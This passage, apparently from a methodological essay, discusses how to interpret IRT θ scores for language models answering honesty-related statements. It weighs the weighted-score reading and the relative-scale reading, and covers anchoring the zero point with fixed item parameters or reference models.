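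Borsboom and colleagues object that if θ is only a weighted score, every set of items defines its own θ. It then makes no sense to say that two halves of a questionnaire measure the same thing, or to give different respondents different items and compare them. They also ask why anyone who holds this view would take the weights from an IRT model, since under it no weighting is more correct than another.

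One can answer the first objection by defining the kind of item in advance, for example as every statement that 40 given templates can produce, and treating the questionnaire as a sample from that collection. Two halves of the questionnaire then estimate the same average. The second objection is stronger. If θ is a summary, a plain average of the probabilities is enough and is easier to explain, so a researcher who prefers discrimination weights has to explain their purpose. The view that θ is a summary would gain support if random halves of the items produced similar rankings of the models but θ predicted answers to single items poorly, or if the rankings changed when the kind of item changed.

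### Is it only a place among the models sampled?

A third view builds on the group reading and emphasizes that θ = 0 marks only the average of the sampled models. Suppose every developer retrains its models, and the log-odds of accepting each honesty statement rise by 0.75. With discriminations of 1.5, a new fit would lower every location by 0.5 and leave every θ unchanged, even though all the models had become stricter about lying. If the researcher had kept the old item parameters, every θ would have risen by 0.5.

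This relative view suits many practical purposes. Someone choosing between two models wants to know which is stricter about lying, and a prompt that makes all models slightly stricter doesn't affect the comparison. A table with one answer per model and item can support only this view, because it contains no evidence about whether any single model follows the curve. It would be right to go no further than the relative view if the differences between models persisted with new items and new comparison groups, while the profiles of single models kept departing from the 2PL's predictions.

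A model can have a disposition even if its position is measured on a relative scale. If we report a child's height in centimetres above the class average, the number changes when a tall classmate leaves, but the child still has a height. Keeping the item parameters fixed, or including the same reference models in every study, stops the zero point from shifting. This doesn't help when no single position can describe a model's answers. In that case, the profile of probabilities is more informative than θ.
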